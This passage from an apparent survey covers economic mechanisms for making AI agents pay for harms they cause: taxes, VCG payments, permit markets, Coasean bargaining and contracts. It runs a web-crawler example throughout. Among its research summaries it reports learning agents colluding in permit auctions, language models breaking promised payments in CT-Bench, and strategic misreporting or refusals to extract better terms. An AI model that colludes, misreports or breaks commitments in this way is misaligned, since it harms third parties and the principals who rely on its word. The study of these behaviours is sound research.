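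The charges settle only under certain conditions, one of which is that the players' equilibrium responds smoothly to them. The crawler would break this condition because it has only three fixed speeds. At full speed, the last unit of traffic costs the website 40, so the charge per unit would climb towards 40. Once it passed 30, the agent would drop to half speed, where the last unit costs only 10. The charge would then fall back below 30, and the agent would speed up again.

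### A planner that learns the tax

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, replace the authority's estimates with trial and error. The name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. Several agents share a simulated world, and each learns to maximize its own reward. A central planner observes the world and every agent's action and reward. It then sets a tax rate *θ*ᵢ for each agent *i* and a share *δ*ᵢ of the revenue for that agent to receive as an allowance:

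adjusted reward = *r*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

The planner is also a learning agent, and its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. An extra term in its training discourages it from collecting more or less than it pays out.

One test was Escape Room, a game in which an agent gets a reward of 10 for opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. Every other move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. Selfish agents stay put or wait at the door for someone else to pull the lever. The best total is 9 with two agents, where one must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, where two must. LOPT reached the best total in both versions. Agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely, and LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward one another, came close but was unstable. LOPT's planner taxed the agent that went through the door and rewarded the ones that pulled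 the lever.

The other test was Cleanup, where agents earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and cleaning earns nothing. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best total on both a small and a larger map, while several other methods that did well on the small map fell behind on the larger one. With five agents on a much bigger map, LOPT outperformed three other learning methods. In one five-agent run, two agents picked apples full time and were taxed heavily, one cleaned full time and received a large allowance, and two did some of each.

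The theory behind LOPT is weaker than these results. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the best achievable total minus the total under the agent's actual choice, with everyone else acting as they should. For the crawler at full speed, this is 60 − 50 = 10. A tax of 10 would leave the principal 90 at full speed and 70 at half speed, so the agent would not slow down. The tax is too low because the definition subtracts the agent's own extra gain of 30 from the website's extra loss of 40. Their theorems also leave out the agents' influence on one another. The experiments don't depend on the definition, since the planner searches for tax rates that raise total reward.

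These charges depend on a planner that can read every agent's reward directly. A real authority would have to ask the website what it loses, and the website has a reason to exaggerate even if it receives none of the money. If it claimed to lose 80 when the crawler runs at half speed, it could push the charge above the agent's gain of 70 and keep the crawler out. The website would avoid a loss of 10, but the agent's principal would be worse off by 60.

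### Making honesty pay

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this motive. Every party reports what each possible joint action is worth to it. The operator of the mechanism chooses the action *a*\* with the highest reported total, and party *i* then pays

*p*ᵢ = max over *b* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*b*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*)

Here *v*ⱼ(*b*) is the value party *j* reports for action *b*. The first term is the most value the others could have had if the operator had ignored party *i*. The second is the value they get when party *i* is included. The difference is how much the others lose because party *i* is present.

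In the crawler example, the reported totals are 50 at full speed, 60 at half speed and 0 for no visit, so the operator chooses half speed.

| | Agent | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for the other party | 0 (no visit) | 100 (full speed) |
| What the other party gets at half speed | −10 | 70 |
| Payment | 10 | 30 |
| Own value at half speed | 70 | −10 |
| Result after payment | 60 | −40 |

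The agent pays 10 for the harm it does, but the website pays 30 for slowing the agent down, on top of the 10 it loses from the crawling.

Neither side can do better by lying. If the website claims losses of 150 at full speed and 80 at half speed, the operator keeps the crawler out, and the website owes the 100 that the agent could have gained. If the website claims to lose only 10 at full speed, the agent crawls at full speed and the website loses 50. If the agent claims a gain of 200 from full speed, it crawls at full speed, pays 50 and ends with 50 instead of 60. In general, party *i*'s result equals the joint total minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports, so that party does best when the joint total is as high as possible.

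*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether language models bid truthfully in a single-item auction under the VCG rule. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best policy. The item was worth 40, 65 and 90 to the three bidders. As the top bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time, because even 75 was well above the runner-up's value. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that a good outcome doesn't guarantee accurate reports. If the bidders' values had been closer, the same errors could have sent the item to the wrong bidder.

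### Why the harmed party ends up paying

VCG's guarantee that no honest party loses by taking part doesn't cover the website, which finishes at −40. The guarantee assumes that every party values every outcome at zero or more, as Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) state in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof shows why this matters. Let *b* be the action with the highest total value to everyone except party *i*. The operator could have chosen *b*, so the action it chose has at least as high a total value to all parties. Party *i*'s result is therefore at least *v*ᵢ(*b*), its own value for *b*. A bidder in an auction values losing at 0, so it can't end below 0. For the website, *b* is crawling at full speed, which it values at −50, so it is guaranteed only to do no worse than −50.

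Adding 50 to each of the website's values would formally satisfy the condition. Its reported values would become 0, 40 and 50, and its result would be 10, but its payment and bank balance would be the same as before. The 10 measures its improvement over an unrestrained crawl, which would have cost it 50. The website would still be 40 worse off than if it had received no visit at all.

Ng and colleagues find the same problem in an ordinary sale. Suppose a good is worth 60 to its owner and 100 to a buyer. The VCG rule transfers the good and charges the buyer 60, but the owner gets nothing and is 60 worse off. If the good is instead worth 100 to the owner and 60 to the buyer, no sale takes place, but the owner has to pay 60 to keep the good.

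One repair is to require no payments when no sale takes place. In the first case, the buyer still pays 60, but the seller now receives 100. Each gains 40, and the operator is 40 short. The operator could instead buy the good from its owner and then auction it, but this also needs a subsidy. Applying the first repair to the crawler means choosing which situation should involve no payments.

| Payment rule | Agent pays | Website pays | Agent's result | Website's result | Operator's balance |
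|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VCG | 10 | 30 | 60 | −40 | +40 |
| No payments if the crawler stays away | 10 | −70 | 60 | 60 | −60 |
| No payments if it crawls at full speed | −40 | 30 | 110 | −40 | −10 |

A negative payment means that the party receives money. All three rules lead to a half-speed crawl and reward honest reports. The second leaves the website better off than with no visit, but each side receives the full joint gain of 60, so an outsider has to supply another 60. Under the third, each side gains 10 compared with an unrestrained crawl, and the outsider supplies 10. This shortfall is an example of a general limit on trade under private information, which a later section covers along with transaction costs.

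Handing the agent's payment to the website under the standard rule would give the website a reason to lie again, because its report would set its own income. With honest reports, the website would end at −30. If it claimed to lose 100 at full speed and 60 at half speed, the operator would still choose half speed, but the agent would pay 60 and the website would end at +20.

VCG also takes a lot of computation. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) considers the mechanism for a market in power cuts on an electricity grid but uses it only as a benchmark. Besides possibly running a deficit, the mechanism would require an operator with *N* participants to solve *N* + 1 optimization problems for each event, one with everybody and one with each participant left out. Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, use VCG-style charges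 to divide airspace among autonomous aircraft whose operators might misstate their preferences. Finding the best division exactly was too hard, so they approximated it in three stages. The proof that operators do best by reporting honestly assumes an exact optimum, so Chakrabarti and Dixit don't claim that it holds for their version.

### Charging for each joint action

A crawler makes many decisions, and each affects what it and others can do later. Ng and colleagues extend VCG to such sequences of decisions. At every time step, each agent submits a value for each possible joint action. The operator selects the joint action with the highest total value, the environment changes in response, and each agent receives its reward minus the VCG payment. An agent's value for a joint action is the reward it expects from then on, minus the payments it expects to make later.

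They prove that an agent maximizes its expected result by submitting its true values, as long as all the others do the same. This is a weaker guarantee than in one-off VCG, where honesty is best whatever the others report. They also prove that no agent expects to lose by taking part, again provided that all values are zero or more. A website harmed by the crawling would have a negative value, so this second guarantee would not cover it, just as in the single decision.

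Both proofs assume that the agents know how their world works and what the payments will be. Without that knowledge, the wrong agent can win. Suppose two agents are at the entrance to a narrow tunnel that only one can enter, and the treasure inside is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent enters, pays 90 and gains 10. But if the first agent subtracts the payment it expects to make and reports 10, while the second reports 90, the second gets the treasure. Ng and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that honest reporting is harder to secure from agents that are still learning their own values.

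They apply the idea to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that makes paperclips until it has used up everything people need. In their account, each extra paperclip would bring the system less reward, while the growing damage would make stopping production worth more to everyone else. Eventually, the others' combined value for stopping would exceed the system's value for continuing, and the operator would choose to stop.

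This works only if the agents are on a fairly equal footing. Ng and colleagues accept that if one superintelligent agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's, production stops only when that agent wants it to. The payment rule is also awkward because a town whose report tipped the decision would have to pay for whatever the others lost, including the value of the forgone paperclips to their maker.

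The system would also have to accept the operator's choice. Ng and colleagues say there is no fundamental way to enforce VCG on powerful agents outside purpose-built platforms, and that it would fail with agents "in the wild", which is where most web crawlers operate. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose building such platforms as markets, cut off from the open internet, where AI agents can get outside data only through approved gateways. An operator could charge a crawler at such a gateway, but could not charge a crawler that reaches the website directly.

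### Permits to cause harm

Under cap-and-trade, an authority fixes the total amount of harm instead of its price. It issues a limited number of permits, each for one unit of harm, and lets the holders trade them. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a system to make AI companies use less computation. They describe two common ways of giving out free permits. Grandfathering gives each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Benchmarking gives each company permits equal to its current output times a standard amount of emissions per unit, so a company that emits less than the standard has permits left over to sell.

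Ng and colleagues simulate a permit market with two oil refineries. Each earns $0.20 per litre of fuel and can make 100 million litres a day, but the second emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first for the same output. Without restrictions, both run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. A charge of $190 per ton, the assumed cost of the damage, cuts daily production to about 63 million litres at the first refinery and 51 million at the second, and cuts their combined emissions to 28,682 tons.

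In the permit version, the authority caps emissions at 15,000 tons a day and sells the permits in five batches of 3,000. The higher bidder for each batch pays the other refinery's bid. If each refinery bids what a batch would add to its profit, the cleaner one wins three batches and the dirtier one wins two. Together they pay $11.2 million, or about $750 per permit.

When learning agents did the bidding, those rewarded for their own refinery's profit brought the average price down to about $100. Agents rewarded for the two refineries' joint profit brought it to zero and kept a combined $19.49 million, although they never communicated and saw only how many permits each had won. When each agent was also rewarded for the other's losses, the price stayed at around $550. Honest bidding is optimal in a single auction of this type, but not necessarily in a series, where each purchase changes later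 bids.

The cap held in every case, because nobody could emit without a permit. Collusion cost the authority its revenue and made the price useless as a measure of what the permits were worth. To choose the cap, the authority still needs to know the gains as well as the losses. One permit for 1 unit of traffic gives the best result for a single crawler at the ordinary website. But if two crawlers each gain 70 from their first unit, letting both crawl at half speed gives 140 − 50 = 90, while a single permit gives 60.

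Ng and colleagues trace cap-and-trade to Coasean bargaining, but the refineries buy permits from an authority and compete only with each other. Bornstein and Bedi's companies also trade among themselves. The people who suffer the harm can't take part in the market in either scheme. Suppose the authority issues two permits for the ordinary website and the crawler holds both. The second permit is worth 30 to the crawler, but keeping it unused is worth 40 to the website. If the rules allowed the website to bid, it could buy that permit at any price between 30 and 40, and both sides would be better off.

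## Bargaining between an agent and the party it harms

The website and the crawler's principal can make that trade without permits or an authority. If the law lets crawlers in, the website can pay the principal for a slower crawl. If the law lets the website keep crawlers out, the principal can pay for access. Free bargaining would lead to half speed in either case, according to an argument by Coase that economists later named the Coase theorem.

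### Two claims in one theorem

Coase's own example was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. The two negotiate until their combined output is worth as much as possible, and they reach the same result whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, splits this into an efficiency claim, that bargaining maximises joint value whoever initially holds the right, and an invariance claim, that the outcome is the same whoever initially holds it. The efficiency claim can hold when the invariance claim fails, because if several outcomes are efficient, changing who initially holds the right could move the parties from one to another.

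Economists have stated the Coase theorem in dozens of ways, some of them inconsistent with each other. In Medema's version, efficiency requires rational parties and zero transaction costs, which he defines to include the cost of information. When these costs are zero, all rights are fully specified, one party can always compensate another, and everyone knows everything about everyone else.

Invariance also requires that people's budgets not limit how strongly they can express their valuations, and that their utility functions be "uniformly affine". Roughly, this second condition means that an extra unit of money adds the same amount to everyone's well-being, rich or poor, so moving money between the parties never changes which outcome is best.

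Coase did not call the negotiation result a theorem; George Stigler, later his colleague at the University of Chicago, did so in a 1966 textbook. The result fills only 14 of the article's 44 pages, and Coase wrote almost nothing about it for the next two decades. He used the case of costless bargaining to show that Pigou's taxes would be unnecessary in the frictionless world that economists were assuming. He was mainly interested in the real world, where markets, firms and governments are all costly ways to coordinate, and where the choice is between imperfect arrangements, including doing nothing. Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark because no real policy problem meets its conditions.

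### The confectioner and the doctor

The dispute between the confectioner and the doctor was a real case, *Sturges v Bridgman*, which an English court decided in 1879. The confectioner, in London's Wigmore Street, had used one mortar and pestle for more than 60 years and another for more than 26. The doctor moved into neighbouring premises in Wimpole Street and, as Coase recounts, had no trouble for eight years. He then built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the confectioner's premises, and successfully sued over the noise and vibration.

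Coase pointed out that the ruling did not have to determine how the two men used their premises. Suppose the machinery was worth 300 to the confectioner and quiet was worth 200 to the doctor. After losing the case, the confectioner could have paid the doctor between 200 and 300 for permission to carry on. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have offered at most 200 for quiet, and the confectioner would have refused. The machinery runs whoever wins, and if the two values were swapped, it would stop whoever wins.

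This argument concerns what the two could have agreed. Coase's use of the case has drawn criticism. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) revisits a dispute that began in 1996, when Brian Simpson questioned whether Coase's discussion was legally competent and Coase replied.

### The crawler under either right

Suppose first that the agent may crawl as it likes, so without a deal it crawls at full speed. The website could pay the principal to slow the crawl to half speed, and as with the second permit, any price between 30 and 40 would leave both better off. They won't agree to stop the crawl altogether, because the principal would want at least 100 and the website would save only 50.

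If the website may refuse all crawling, both sides get 0 without a deal. A half-speed crawl gains the agent 70 and costs the website 10, so the principal can pay anything between 10 and 70 for it. The principal could also buy a full-speed crawl, but the extra speed is worth 30 to the agent and costs the website 40, so no extra payment would satisfy both.

| Who holds the right | Result without a deal (agent, website) | Price range for half speed | Price with an even split | Agent's final position | Website's final position |
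|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may crawl | 100, −50 | Website pays 30 to 40 | 35 | 105 | −45 |
| Website may refuse | 0, 0 | Agent pays 10 to 70 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The agent crawls at half speed in both cases, and the joint total is 60. But the right is worth 75 to whichever side holds it. The theorem also does not determine the price within each range. The two sides might split the gain evenly, or a tougher bargainer might take nearly all of it.

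When Coase first made the argument, in a 1959 paper on broadcasting frequencies, the journal's editor, Aaron Director, objected that producers who aren't liable for harm will cause too much of it. Coase refused to remove the passage, and one evening he defended it to a group of Chicago economists and won them over. The crawler example shows why the objection fails when bargaining is free. Once the website offers 35 for a half-speed crawl, a principal that chooses full speed gains 30 but forgoes the 35, which has the same effect as being charged 35.

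### When the right changes the outcome

The invariance claim can fail when the harm isn't a loss of money. Suppose a volunteer runs the website for no income, and the 40 measures their frustration when it slows down. If the agent may crawl, the volunteer needs at least 30 in cash to buy a slower crawl. If they have only 20 to spare, the agent continues at full speed. If the volunteer may refuse, the agent pays the volunteer instead, and they can agree on half speed. A business whose hosting bill would fall by 40 doesn't have this problem, because it could borrow the payment and repay it from the saving.

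People may also demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The same volunteer, with more cash, might pay up to 40 to slow the crawler but demand 80 to let it in at half speed. The agent would gain only 70, so it would stay away. Medema's rationality condition rules out this pattern, but real website owners may not meet that condition.

Bargaining also gives the party causing harm a reason to threaten more of it. Suppose the agent could crawl at double speed, gaining 95 and costing the website 90. Full speed earns the agent 100, so it would not otherwise choose double speed. But if the website believes the threat, it will pay up to 80 for a half-speed crawl, and the agent will accept as little as 25. Splitting the gains evenly raises the price from 35 to 52.5. The joint total stays at 60 unless the agent spends something to make the threat believable. Coase excluded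 such spending in his 1959 paper but did not repeat the exclusion in 1960.

The payments might also attract more crawlers. If anyone may launch one, a website that pays the first to slow down still has no protection from the next. Medema explains that the efficiency claim holds only if the group of right-holders is closed, so that a newcomer can join only by buying a right from an existing member. Land around an airport meets this condition because somebody already owns all of it, but the open web does not unless websites hold the right to refuse crawlers.

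### Bargaining with unknown payoffs

The Coase theorem's assumption of full information is especially demanding for software agents. A newly deployed crawler may not know how much it gains from each crawling speed, and a website may not know how much each speed harms it. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the theorem still holds when both sides have to learn their payoffs by trial and error.

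The model is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff from the action it chose. Two players do this for *T* rounds. The upstream player, here the crawler, has an average payoff *u*(*a*) that depends only on its own action *a*. The downstream player, the website, has an average payoff *w*(*a*, *b*) that depends on its own action *b* as well as on *a*. In the simple example, the website has no action to choose, so *w* depends only on *a*.

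A player's regret is the total it has lost by not choosing its best action in every round. A player is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero. The joint shortfall is the difference between the best possible joint total over *T* rounds and the total the players achieve.

Scheid and colleagues begin with a game in which the players can't pay each other. They assume that the upstream player has a single best action and that this action lowers the joint total, whatever the downstream player does. If the upstream player's regret is *R*, the expected joint shortfall is at least

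*T*Δ − *R*Δ/*δ*

Here Δ is the joint loss per round when the upstream player takes its favourite action, and *δ* is what that player would lose by switching to its next-best action. For the crawler, Δ is 10 and *δ* is 30, so the shortfall is at least 10*T* − *R*/3. Since *R* grows more slowly than *T*, the two sides together end up losing about 10 per round. Better learning by the crawler doesn't help, because it only makes the crawler choose full speed more reliably.

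Scheid and colleagues describe this as a game without property rights. When they add property rights, the upstream player is as free to choose as before, but the downstream player can now pay it. In each round, the downstream player names an action and a payment, which the upstream player receives only if it takes that action. The smallest payment that makes action *a* worth taking is

*τ*\*(*a*) = max *u* − *u*(*a*)

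where max *u* is the most the upstream player could earn without any payment. For the crawler, this payment is 0 for full speed, 30 for half speed and 100 for staying away. The downstream player keeps *w*(*a*, *b*) − *τ*\*(*a*), which equals the joint total minus max *u*. It can't affect max *u*, so it does best for itself by choosing the actions with the highest joint total. After paying, the website would have −50 at full speed, −40 at half speed and −100 with no crawl, so it buys half speed. It pays the minimum of 30 and keeps the whole joint gain of 10, leaving the agent with 100.

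### How the website finds the price

The downstream player, here the website, doesn't know these minimum payments in advance. Scheid and colleagues give it a procedure called BELGIC, which it uses to estimate the minimum payment for each action and then learn which action to pay for.

To find the lowest payment the crawler will accept for running at half speed, the website might start by offering 50. It repeats each offer over a long batch of rounds, because a crawler that is still learning sometimes refuses a good offer by mistake. If the crawler accepts 50 in most rounds, the website tries 25. If the crawler mostly refuses 25, the website tries 37.5, then 31.25, and so on towards 30. The search ends when the crawler wavers between accepting and refusing, because the offer is then close to the lowest it will accept.

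Once it has a price for every action, the website adds a small margin to each so that the crawler will clearly prefer to accept. It then subtracts these prices from its own payoffs and uses a standard bandit algorithm to find the action with the highest net payoff.

The proof requires the upstream player to learn reasonably well. Its average payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over any batch of *t* rounds in which the payment attached to each action stays fixed, its regret must be at most *Ct*^*κ* with high probability, for some constant *C* and some *κ* below 1. The standard UCB algorithm, which favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, meets this condition with *κ* = 1/2. The downstream player must also know upper bounds on *C* and *κ*.

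These limits determine how long each batch has to be. Suppose a batch lasts *T*^*α* rounds and the website wants to know the price to within *T*^(−*β*). If an offer exceeds the minimum by that amount, the crawler loses at least *T*^(−*β*) each time it refuses. Because its regret is limited, it can mistakenly refuse at most *CT*^(*ακ* + *β*) times. For these refusals to be a small share of a long batch, *ακ* + *β* must be less than *α*, or equivalently *β*/*α* < 1 − *κ*.

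When the upstream player uses UCB, the downstream player can set *α* = 3/4 and *β* = 1/4. The joint shortfall then grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, which is the online version of the Coase theorem.

The guaranteed bound on the average shortfall shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The constants are also large. With three actions and a trillion rounds, the explicit bound on the downstream player's regret is still about 50 per round, even though the upstream player's payoffs are at most 1. The theorem shows that the bargain eventually works, but a website couldn't use it to usefully estimate how long that will take.

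A simulation by Scheid and colleagues gives some evidence that the method can work sooner. Two firms with 10 possible actions interacted for 5 million rounds. An output of 5 was best for the upstream firm alone, and 8 was best for the two firms together. With payments, the upstream firm's choices converged to 8.

The same method works if the downstream player holds the right and dictates the upstream player's action. The upstream player then makes the offers and searches for the lowest price the downstream player will accept. The crawler would learn to pay 10 for half speed, which leaves it with 60 and the website with 0. It again runs at the same speed whichever side holds the right. The right is worth 40 to its holder, less than the 75 under even splits, because the side without the right makes the offers and keeps the whole gain from the deal.

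### Strategic refusals and lasting harm

A strategic crawler could exploit the website's search by refusing every offer below 39. The website would then conclude that it must pay 39 for half speed, and the crawler would collect 9 more than the minimum in every later round. The online theorem excludes this tactic because a crawler that refuses an offer of 35 loses 5 in that round, which adds to its regret.

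*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) considers an agent that may lie to get better terms later. The agent has private information that changes from round to round, and it reports this information to the party trying to influence it. That party sees the reports and its own payoffs, but not the agent's actions or payoffs. To discourage lying, it waits before responding to what it learns. The agent values future rewards less than present ones, so a delayed benefit from lying is worth little to it. If each round of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, for example, a benefit 50 rounds away is worth about 0.5% of what it would be worth now.

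With this delay, the learning party's regret grows roughly as √*T*, slower than in the online Coase theorem. But Wu and colleagues measure only that party's success, and the policy that is best for it may not maximize the joint total. The method would also be weaker against a patient crawler, which loses little by waiting.

Harm can also build up over time, as when each visit uses part of a website's monthly data allowance. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the two-stage method to settings where the agent's actions change the state of the world. The paying party estimates a separate price for each action in each state, which requires the agent to visit every state often enough. Helou states that the average joint shortfall again approaches zero.

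The proof defines a rational agent by comparing the agent's results with those of the policy that would be best for it without payments. An agent that ignored every payment and followed that policy would therefore count as perfectly rational, even though no payment could change its behaviour. Scheid and colleagues avoid this problem by including the payments when they calculate the agent's best choice.

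Helou also simulated an agent that could reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a costly detour that reduced the pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour lowered pollution and raised the joint total. This result supports the general case for payments, but it doesn't test the search for prices, because Helou set the subsidy in advance to match the agent's cost.

### More than two parties

With three parties, bargaining may have no stable result even if it costs nothing. Medema discusses an example in which factories A and B pollute a third firm, C. Together the three can earn $40,000. A and B can earn $15,000 without C, A and C can earn $31,000 without B, and B and C can earn $36,000 without A. A split is stable only if each pair gets at least what it could earn on its own. Adding these three requirements counts each firm's share twice, so the total must be at least half of $82,000,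 or $41,000. The three have only $40,000, so some pair can always do better by leaving, and they may renegotiate endlessly. Later work traced the problem to the extra profit that A and B could make by merging. Binding contracts can also prevent the endless renegotiation.

*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) extends the learning models to larger groups, with the players arranged in a tree. Each player's payoff depends on its own action and those of the players directly below it, whom it can pay. The paper proves that these payments lead the whole tree towards the joint optimum, provided nobody manipulates anyone else. Players higher up have to wait for those below to learn, so the guarantee weakens with height. For a player at level *d*, counting from the bottom, the bound on regret grows as *T*^(1 − 1/(2*d*²)), which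 is *T*^(7/8) at the second level and *T*^(17/18) at the third.

A tree can represent one website that pays several crawlers, even when the harm depends on their combined traffic. It can't represent one crawler that harms many websites, because each player in a tree has only one player above it.

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) covers that case, as long as each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-party interactions. Players promise each other payments that are due only if the recipient follows an agreed plan. In one of the paper's games, two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, either could gain 0.4 by defecting, which would reduce the other's payoff by 0.6. Each can therefore promise the other between 0.4 and 0.6 for cooperating. If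 the promises are equal, the payments cancel out and both players keep their 0.6.

Liu and colleagues prove that suitable promises can support the best joint outcome in any game of this kind. But their guarantee only covers a player who changes either its promises or its actions, and a player might still gain by changing both together. Preventing this requires a mediator who makes each player accept or reject the whole package. Several crawlers on the ordinary website would not fit the two-party structure, because the website's loss depends on their combined traffic.

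Payments that benefit everyone in a deal can harm people outside it. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models users who decide what their learning agents will pay others for each outcome. With two players, neither ends up worse off than without payments, although their combined payoff may fall short of the maximum. In auctions, however, the bidders' agents learn to collude. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidders can keep almost all of the value and leave the seller with almost no revenue. Similarly, a crawler's principal could pay a website to shut out rival crawlers, and the price would not include the rivals' losses.

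## Contracts between agents in experiments

The case for bargaining depends on both sides recognizing a good deal and then carrying it out. Researchers have tested whether AI agents do both, first with agents that learn by trial and error and more recently with language models that write their own contract terms.

### Contracts that move reward

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let learning agents sign a contract before a game begins. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between the agents, depending on the state of the game and what each agent does. Any other agent can veto the rule. If none does, it binds them all until the game ends. A signed contract changes what each action earns but doesn't forbid any action, so an agent can't break it.

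The two-player example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting (acting selfishly) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the contract, a player who defects must transfer 1.5 to the other.

| Choices | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3 and 0 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
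| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

Without the contract, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract's fine turns that gain into a loss of 0.5, so both players cooperate and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 has this effect. Both players sign because each gets −1 with the contract and would get −2 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version for agents that can see the whole state of the game and write terms for every state and action. If no agent relies on threats it wouldn't carry out, the agents reach the highest possible total reward. The agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, because it only has to leave the others no worse off than if they had refused. The guarantee also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, one can steer the game towards states that improve its bargaining position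 in the next negotiation, and the total reward may fall.

The experiments tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each agent chose how much to invest in a fund that paid back 1.2 for every 1 invested, split equally among the group. The third was Cleanup, the game of apples and waste in which Hua and colleagues tested their learned tax. In the fourth, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so picking too many leaves fewer for everyone later. The fifth was about an ambulance in traffic.

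The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the agents negotiated only the size of a payment. In Cleanup, the other agents paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple from a sparse patch paid the others up to 10.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint total at every group size. Agents trained only on their own rewards did far worse, as did agents that could give reward away but couldn't commit to it in advance. In Cleanup, which was harder, ordinary training with contracts fell short with four or eight agents, probably because an agent has to judge a contract before it has learned how everyone will behave under it.

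Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. The agents then matched or beat a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximize the total reward, in all the Cleanup, Harvest and ambulance games except Harvest with two agents. Those two had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way, and they did best without contracts. These results show that learning agents can agree on how much reward a contract should transfer, but not that they can work out what it should be about, since the researchers had already decided that.

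Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyze a contract that doesn't need to list actions. Before the game, the agents agree to give one another fixed fractions of all their future rewards, so each benefits when the others do well. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation becomes the better choice for both players once each gives the other more than a third of its reward. The necessary fraction depends on which agents affect which others. In some games it doesn't rise with the number of players, while in others a large group has to share almost all of its rewards.

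### Language models that propose their own terms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models more freedom. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas and were told to maximize their own points. Each player proposed a contract that set payments for particular actions. The players then voted on the proposals, and the winning one took effect if they accepted it.

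On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without any help. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts raised the average to 0.80. Letting players delegate their choice to a mediator with a published plan raised it to 0.70, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 0.59. Records of how strangers had behaved raised it to only 0.23 to 0.32.

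The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to their own interest, even when they cooperated, so the contracts didn't depend on goodwill. The contracts also worked under competition, which Tewolde and colleagues simulated with a population of users who gradually switch to whichever model earns most. The average score rose to almost 1 with contracts and fell to 0.02 without them.

A high total can hide large transfers between the players. Without reasoning before it answered, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Contracts also made one easy game harder, in which the players only have to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes. They were the only method that failed to help the two weakest models in that game.

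### Promises on a coloured board

Payments under these contracts were automatic. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game called CT-Bench in which agents can also make promises and break them. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player has 14 red chips and the other 14 blue, and each has 2 green chips for the start and goal squares. Players score nothing unless they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The shortest route uses 6 of a player's 16 chips, so the best possible score is 70 each, or 140 together.

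There are 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 *independent* boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 *mutually dependent* boards, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, players can't swap chips, but a player can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's future moves, usually in return for a similar promise. Either player can later refuse to keep their promise. As in business, whoever receives help first may be tempted not to return it, because they may no longer need to.

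GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models each played against copies of themselves. On average, they failed to make 32% of the payments they promised, but the figure was 1% for Haiku and 94% for the smaller Qwen model. On the asymmetric boards, no model ever got both players a higher score than each could have achieved alone.

That last result depends on the delay between promise and payment. In another version, where players swapped chips directly, both beat their solo scores without any contract on 20% of asymmetric boards, and on 42% with the larger Llama model.

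### Contracts in code and in words

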